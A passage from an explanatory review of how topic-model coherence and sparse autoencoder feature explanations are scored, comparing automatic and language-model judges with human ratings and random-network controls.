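|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Intrusion | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

ChatGPT's ratings were significantly closer to people's than NPMI or C_v scores were, even though Stammbach and colleagues used the most favourable settings for both coherence measures. In the intrusion task, ChatGPT found 72.2% of the intruders and people found 71.2%, but they succeeded on different topics. Similar average accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the topics a language model handles well are the ones people find clear.

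Researchers have nevertheless adopted both tasks. *S2WTM* (2025), for example, introduces a new topic model and uses a language model's ratings and intrusion results as evidence of its quality. The ratings are better supported as evidence than the intrusion results.

Stammbach and colleagues also tested whether topics with clear words group documents well. They trained LDA with 20 numbers of topics, from 20 to 400, on summaries of US Congress bills and on Wikipedia articles. They measured the quality of each grouping by the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between human categories and each document's strongest topic. ChatGPT's ratings of the words did not track ARI, but a purity score did. For that score, ChatGPT labelled the ten most typical documents of a topic, and the researchers measured how often the labels agreed.

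On the bills, which have 21 human categories, the word ratings were best with 100 topics, while purity and ARI were both best with 20. Stammbach and colleagues had used the bills to choose their instructions to ChatGPT, so this exact match is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, a topic with a clear word list can evidently be a poor way to sort documents.

### Applying a topic to new documents

Social scientists who use topic models often do sort documents, for instance to measure how much politicians talk about healthcare. Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025), in *ProxAnn*, designed a test that follows this practice in three steps:

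1. A participant reads seven documents that the model associates with a topic, along with 15 keywords, and writes a label for the category.
2. The participant sees seven further documents, from strongly to weakly associated, and rates from 1 to 5 how well each fits the category.
3. The participant ranks the same seven documents by how representative they are.

The score for a topic is Kendall's τ between the person's answers and the model's values for the documents. τ is the number of document pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Seven documents form 21 pairs, so if the rankings differ only by swapping two neighbours, τ is (20 − 1)/21, or about 0.90. Because the test needs only a ranked list of documents, it also works for clusters, where documents can be ranked by their distance to the centre.

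Hoyle and colleagues tested three models on Wikipedia articles and congressional bills. They used eight topics per model for each collection, with at least four recruits per topic. The models were LDA, a neural model and BERTopic, which clusters document vectors from a neural network and then extracts keywords for each cluster. LDA's ranking of documents was the closest to people's rankings, and BERTopic's was the furthest from them. For several BERTopic topics, τ was negative, so the documents the model ranked higher tended to fit people's category less well. Hoyle and colleagues suggest that BERTopic may leave relevant documents out of a topic because it assigns each document to only one cluster.

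The participants' ratings agreed fairly well on Wikipedia (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.55–0.71) but much less on the bills (0.31–0.37). Alpha was 0.80 for clusters built from Wikipedia's human-made categories, so the instructions were clear enough, and low agreement more likely reflects vague topics or specialised text.

Hoyle and colleagues then gave the same task to language models, and call the resulting substitute for a person ProxAnn. For single documents, the stronger models were about as close to the other participants as a randomly chosen person was, and often closer. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, was much worse. Ranking whole topics was harder. The table shows how well each method's ranking of topics matched people's, again as Kendall's τ, using the ratings from the second step:

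| Method | Wikipedia | Bills |
|---|---|---|
| NPMI | −0.15 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| One person against the others | 0.41 | 0.09 |

NPMI did not predict which topics people could apply to documents. With only 24 topics per collection, the study could have missed a weak positive relation, but a strong one is unlikely. The language models did about as well as one more participant, which is a low standard for the bills, where people barely agreed on the ranking. Hoyle and colleagues also caution that ProxAnn replaces only one annotator, so it cannot reveal disagreement between several people, which is a useful sign of a bad topic. They did not test experts pursuing their own research questions.

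Simpler tests with documents can give very high scores. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) grouped conversation summaries by topic and asked people to find the one summary out of six that came from another topic. People were right 93–98% of the time. But the odd summary could come from any other topic, so people may have needed only a rough idea of the theme to spot it, as with random negatives in the image experiments.

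An intrusion test that uses only a cluster's most typical documents can make the cluster look much more coherent than it is. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) describes a test in which a language model is given four sentences from one cluster and has to pick out a fifth that comes from another. The model was right about 94% of the time when the four sentences came from near their cluster's centre, but only 72–77% of the time when they were random members. ProxAnn avoids part of this problem by including weakly associated documents.

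### Specialist texts and changing words

Recent studies have extended the comparison beyond the news and encyclopedia articles of the early experiments. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, trained six kinds of topic model on 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals. Ten philosophy students, who should have had less trouble with unfamiliar words than the participants in the 2021 study, gave almost 4,000 answers. Word intrusion results and coherence scores (here C_v) still did not always agree.

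Prouteau and colleagues also introduced a test of whether topics differ from each other, which word intrusion does not measure. Participants see eight words, half of them in bold, and decide whether the bold words and the rest come from the same topic or from two similar topics. The results seemed to follow topic diversity, the share of top words that are unique across topics, reasonably well. This is encouraging because researchers had rarely checked topic diversity against human judgments, but the result comes from a single collection of texts.

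Topics that change over time are a harder case. A topic about computing may begin with "desktop" and "software" and end with "smartphone" and "cloud", which a reader can follow even if the words rarely occur together. In *When Lexical Change Misleads* (Karakkaparambil James, 2026), three people judged 120 such topics from two models and three collections. The correlation between automatic coherence scores and human coherence ratings ranged from −0.26 to 0.61 across the six combinations of model and collection. With only 20 topics per combination, each correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.4, so chance probably accounts for some of this range.

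Karakkaparambil James also asked GPT-5.5 how similar a topic's meaning was at the beginning and end, and compared its answers with people's. For CoNTM, which Karakkaparambil James had helped to develop, the correlations were 0.50 to 0.72. For DLDA, an older model, they were 0.45 on news articles but slightly negative on the two collections of scientific papers. Even a recent language model can agree with people about one topic model's output but not another's, so researchers need to check it against human answers again when they change the topic model or the texts.

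## Language models as judges, and random networks as controls

A topic model rarely has more than a few hundred topics, so people can rate all of them, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a language model can have millions of features. Researchers therefore have one language model describe each feature and another test the description, without a label set or human participants. They also need to check whether people agree with the resulting scores and whether a network that has learned nothing gets a low score.

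### From example passages to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Run the model under study on a large collection of text and record how strongly each feature is active on each token (a word or part of a word).
2. Show a language model, the explainer, 40 short passages on which a feature is active, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short explanation.
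3. Give the explanation to a second language model, the scorer, and ask it to predict the feature's activity on new passages.

The third step has several versions. In simulation, the scorer predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. In detection, it predicts only whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the feature is active on the marked tokens in a passage. An explanation that names the right words but the wrong contexts can do well in fuzzing and badly in detection. Simulation is the most expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B costs $18,700 by token-by-token simulation and $588 by detection.

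Suppose a feature is active on words such as "return", "retreat" and "regression", and the explanation is "words about going back". The detection test in *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, uses 14 passages per feature. Four come from passages where the feature is active, and ten are random. The scorer might answer as follows:

| | Predicted active | Predicted inactive |
|---|---|---|
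| Feature active | 3 | 1 |
| Feature inactive | 1 | 9 |

The judge is right about 12 of the 14 passages, so its score is 0.86. But a judge that always answered "inactive" would get 10/14, or 0.71. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the success rates on active and inactive passages. It is 0.825 here and 0.5 for the constant answer. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a widely used SAE averaged 0.84 on the SAEBench test, only 0.13 above what the constant answer would get.

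*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapts the intrusion task from topic models so that no explanation is needed. The scorer sees four passages that activate a feature and one that does not, and has to find the odd one out. Features that are easy to recognise but hard to put into words can therefore also score well.

### Agreement with people

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 4 how well explanations fitted particular passages, using 81 explanations and 700 passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. NPMI matched human ratings of single topics about as well in 2014, before neural topic models produced topics that scored high on NPMI but that people did not rate as highly.

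Agreement was higher when people and language models did the same task. Paulo and Belrose scored 56 features by intrusion and found a rank correlation of 0.85 between human accuracy and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. People found 65% of the intruders, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and mostly did better than the language model. But these people were the researchers themselves, who may have been unusually good at recognising features. Agreement also depended on the language model, and was much lower for a small Llama model.

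Other studies report agreement in ways that are hard to compare. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators repeated the scorer's task for 30 features, and their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time. The correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74, possibly because most predictions were easy and the few disagreements fell on the features that separate a good score from a mediocre one. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers judged explanations of 40 features, covering both what activates each feature and how it affects the output. The automated score matched each researcher's yes-or-no decisions for more than 92% of the features. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compared its language-model judge with three graduate students on 100 features, and the judge passed a statistical test for replacing a human annotator.

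*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) gives a less favourable result. A language model and a panel of three psychologists each decided which of 723 candidate features were valid. The model kept 286 and the psychologists 138, with 103 in common. The model therefore found three quarters of the features the psychologists accepted, but they had rejected nearly two thirds of the features it kept. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, works out at about 0.31.

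People can also test the explanations directly. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people read an explanation and chose which of two texts activated the feature. The other text was similar in meaning, like the hard negatives in the image experiments. They chose correctly for an average of 43.67 of 50 features with explanations from the best method, and 31.67 with those from another method. Guessing would give 25. Some explanations evidently help people predict which text activates a feature, even when the texts are similar.

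A feature can have a good explanation score and still fail to activate on texts where it should. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then checked whether the new texts activated it too. Eight features with explanation scores above 0.9 responded to none of the new texts, although the way the texts began may explain three of these failures. Features with scores below 0.6 but high sensitivity tended to look interpretable on inspection.

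### Unstable features and shortcuts

A single feature's score may depend heavily on which passages the researcher draws. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features in each of two language models in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, then repeated the scoring with one choice changed at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between features that persist across repeats, where 1 is perfect.

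With a new random draw of passages, reliability was about 0 for simulation and only 0.07–0.18 for detection. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than expected by chance. When only the wording of the explanation changed, reliability was 0.82–0.93 for detection but only 0.24–0.27 for fuzzing.

Averages over many features are steadier. When *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, the averages had a standard deviation of only 0.004. But the SAEs that researchers want to compare also have similar averages. In van der Ben and colleagues' analysis, SAE design explained at most 11% of the variance in scores, less than the choices of text, passages, explainer and wording combined. A small difference between two papers' scores could therefore come entirely from their procedures.

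The layout of a test may also give away the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 features on Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE features. Most of the activating passages were 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation on the ninth token, in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct the marks, and the rule's accuracy falls to 0.880 if the marks in the inactive passages were placed at random.

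The language models probably did not use this shortcut much, since they rarely followed the middle token in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. But an accuracy of 0.84 does not by itself show that the explanation helped, because a rule that ignores the explanation does better.

Shuffling the explanations among the features directly tests whether simulation scores depend on the explanations. On passages that Chen cut from ordinary text at random positions, they clearly did. A commercial model called Jev averaged 0.331 with the correct explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

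### Clusters of features

Language models can also judge groups of features, much as people judge clusters of photographs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) does this for a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of several layers. This crosscoder used 1,536 features to reconstruct the activations of a small language model trained on children's stories.

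The study clustered features by how strongly each pair acts on the same neurons, rather than by meaning, and obtained 73 clusters. GPT-4o then read up to five feature explanations from one cluster and chose which of five others described a held-out feature from that cluster. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. If it guessed at random whenever it could not identify the answer, it identified the answer in about 57% of cases.

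This is good evidence that features which interact also tend to have related explanations, but weaker evidence that people would recognise the clusters. The four wrong options came from randomly chosen features in other clusters, so a rough theme such as "verbs" could be enough to identify the right one. GPT-4o also wrote the explanations, and any recurring phrasing could make two of them look related.

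Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, add a useful control. They had GPT-5 mini sort features into groups that help explain how a language model reached a particular answer. A language model then read a description of a group and had to find its one member among ten features:

| Groups | Correct feature found |
|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% |
| Made by GPT-5 mini | 80.8–93.4% |
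| Random | 22.1% |
| Guessing | 10% |

Random groups scored more than twice the guessing rate, probably because each group's description was based on all its members, including the feature to be identified. Leaving that feature out of the description, as the crosscoder study did, removes this advantage. GPT-5 mini's groups scored higher than those made by people, but they are not necessarily better, because GPT-5 mini sorted the features by their written descriptions, which the test also uses, while people could consider how the features were connected.

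### Transformers that have learned nothing

Shuffled explanations and random groups test whether a score responds to the right explanation or grouping, but not whether the network learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) therefore trained SAEs in the normal way on transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) that had random parameters.

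They used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training began;
- the trained model with all parameters replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that stand for tokens at the input, and the matching output parameters;
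- a noise control, in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector for every token, so that even two occurrences of the same word look unrelated.

For each SAE, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features and scored their explanations, mainly by fuzzing. They report the chance that the scorer rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, which would be 0.5 if the scorer were guessing. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

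The noise control helps explain the high scores. In a random network, the word "return" always enters as the same vector and goes through the same random calculations. An SAE can learn a feature for the result, and the explanation "the word 'return'" will predict that feature very well. The scores fall sharply when the noise control removes this regularity.

A short calculation shows how such structure survives random parameters. Suppose each input vector x is a sum of a few directions out of many, written x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is a list of mostly zero strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

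Wx = (WD)z.

The directions change, but the sparse list of strengths stays the same, so an SAE can still be used to look for it. In experiments with artificial data and word vectors, Heap and colleagues found signs that a small random network can even make its inputs look sparser. They leave open whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more in the transformers.

Heap and colleagues obtained similar results with detection, which helps answer the objection that fuzzing is the least reliable of the common scores and offers shortcuts in its marks. A scorer that relied on the marks should also have done well on the noise control. However, the evidence is limited to one family of models and one collection of text. Heap and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which explanation scores did separate trained from random single-layer transformers, and another in which SAEs found much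 more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork does not correspond to a single input token.

Despite this result, SAEs may still find something of value in trained models, as Heap and colleagues stress, and the scores may still be right about what people can understand. People can understand a feature that responds to the word "return", whether or not a network had to learn it. A high score therefore cannot show that a feature reflects something the network learned.

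### Measures that could separate trained from random

Heap and colleagues suspected that the random models had simpler features, so they used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. A feature that responds only to "return" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has 3 bits.

In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. It stayed low in the random models. But the noise control had high entropy throughout because its features responded to many different words at random, so high entropy is a sign of abstraction only when the feature also has an explanation that works.

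Some tests need no explanations. Sparse probing measures how well a linear probe can predict a label, such as the language of a text, from only a few SAE features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that a version with 113 datasets was the most reliable test it examined. However, sparse probing depends on a set of labels, which automated explanations were meant to avoid. Two other tests delete features and measure the effect on a classifier. Their scores could get worse as an SAE trained for longer, so neither is a reliable measure of quality. The paper could not check explanation scores against known features, because its artificial features have no text to explain.

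Even sparse probing may not separate a good SAE from a poor one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In one version, the feature directions stayed fixed at random values. When the probe used one feature per label, this version's accuracy was 0.70, the same as a fully trained SAE's. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a label by chance.

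The explanation scores in that study fall for a severely random SAE but barely change under a moderate restriction. A fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and a partly random one scored 0.88. The partly random SAE was the mildest control, in which each direction could move away from its random start as long as its cosine similarity with that start stayed at 0.8 or more. That allows a turn of 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning because two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. When the study instead fixed the parameters that determine what activates each feature, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

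### The same control for mutual information and clusters

A random network would also be a useful baseline for the clustering scores. One would run the same photographs through an untrained network of the same design, apply the same rescaling and K-means with the same K, and score the clusters against the same labels. The chance correction in adjusted mutual information (AMI) instead compares the clusters with randomly shuffled items.

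Suppose most of the 50 dogs in the earlier example stood on grass and most of the cats sat indoors. An untrained network may preserve enough of the colour difference for K-means to produce one cluster of 35 dogs and 15 cats and another of 15 dogs and 35 cats. The mutual information (MI) with species is then 0.12 bits and AMI is about 0.11, even though the network has learned nothing. AMI does not correct for this because it subtracts only the MI expected when the photographs are shuffled, and shuffling breaks the link between dogs and grass. The trained model's 0.28 bits are less impressive against this baseline of 0.12 bits than they would be against zero.

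One should report the two values side by side instead of subtracting one from the other. The trained model may identify the species without using the grass, in which case none of its 0.28 bits come from colour.

Some earlier studies contain parts of this control. Hsu and colleagues scored clusters of MFCCs, which are not learned, alongside HuBERT's. Zimmermann and colleagues included an untrained image network.

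The random-network control works less well with silhouette scores, because they are hard to compare between latent spaces. Scores based on cluster membership, such as AMI or the adjusted Rand index, are a better choice.

The kind of randomness also matters. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, models with random parameters on the scale of the trained ones resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained model did. A careful comparison would include both kinds of random model, with several seeds for each. To apply the same design to the crosscoder test, one could train a crosscoder on a random version of the story model, cluster its features by their interactions, and ask GPT-4o the same questions. If GPT-4o again chose correctly about 66% of the time, the clusters would not be evidence of anything the story model had learned.
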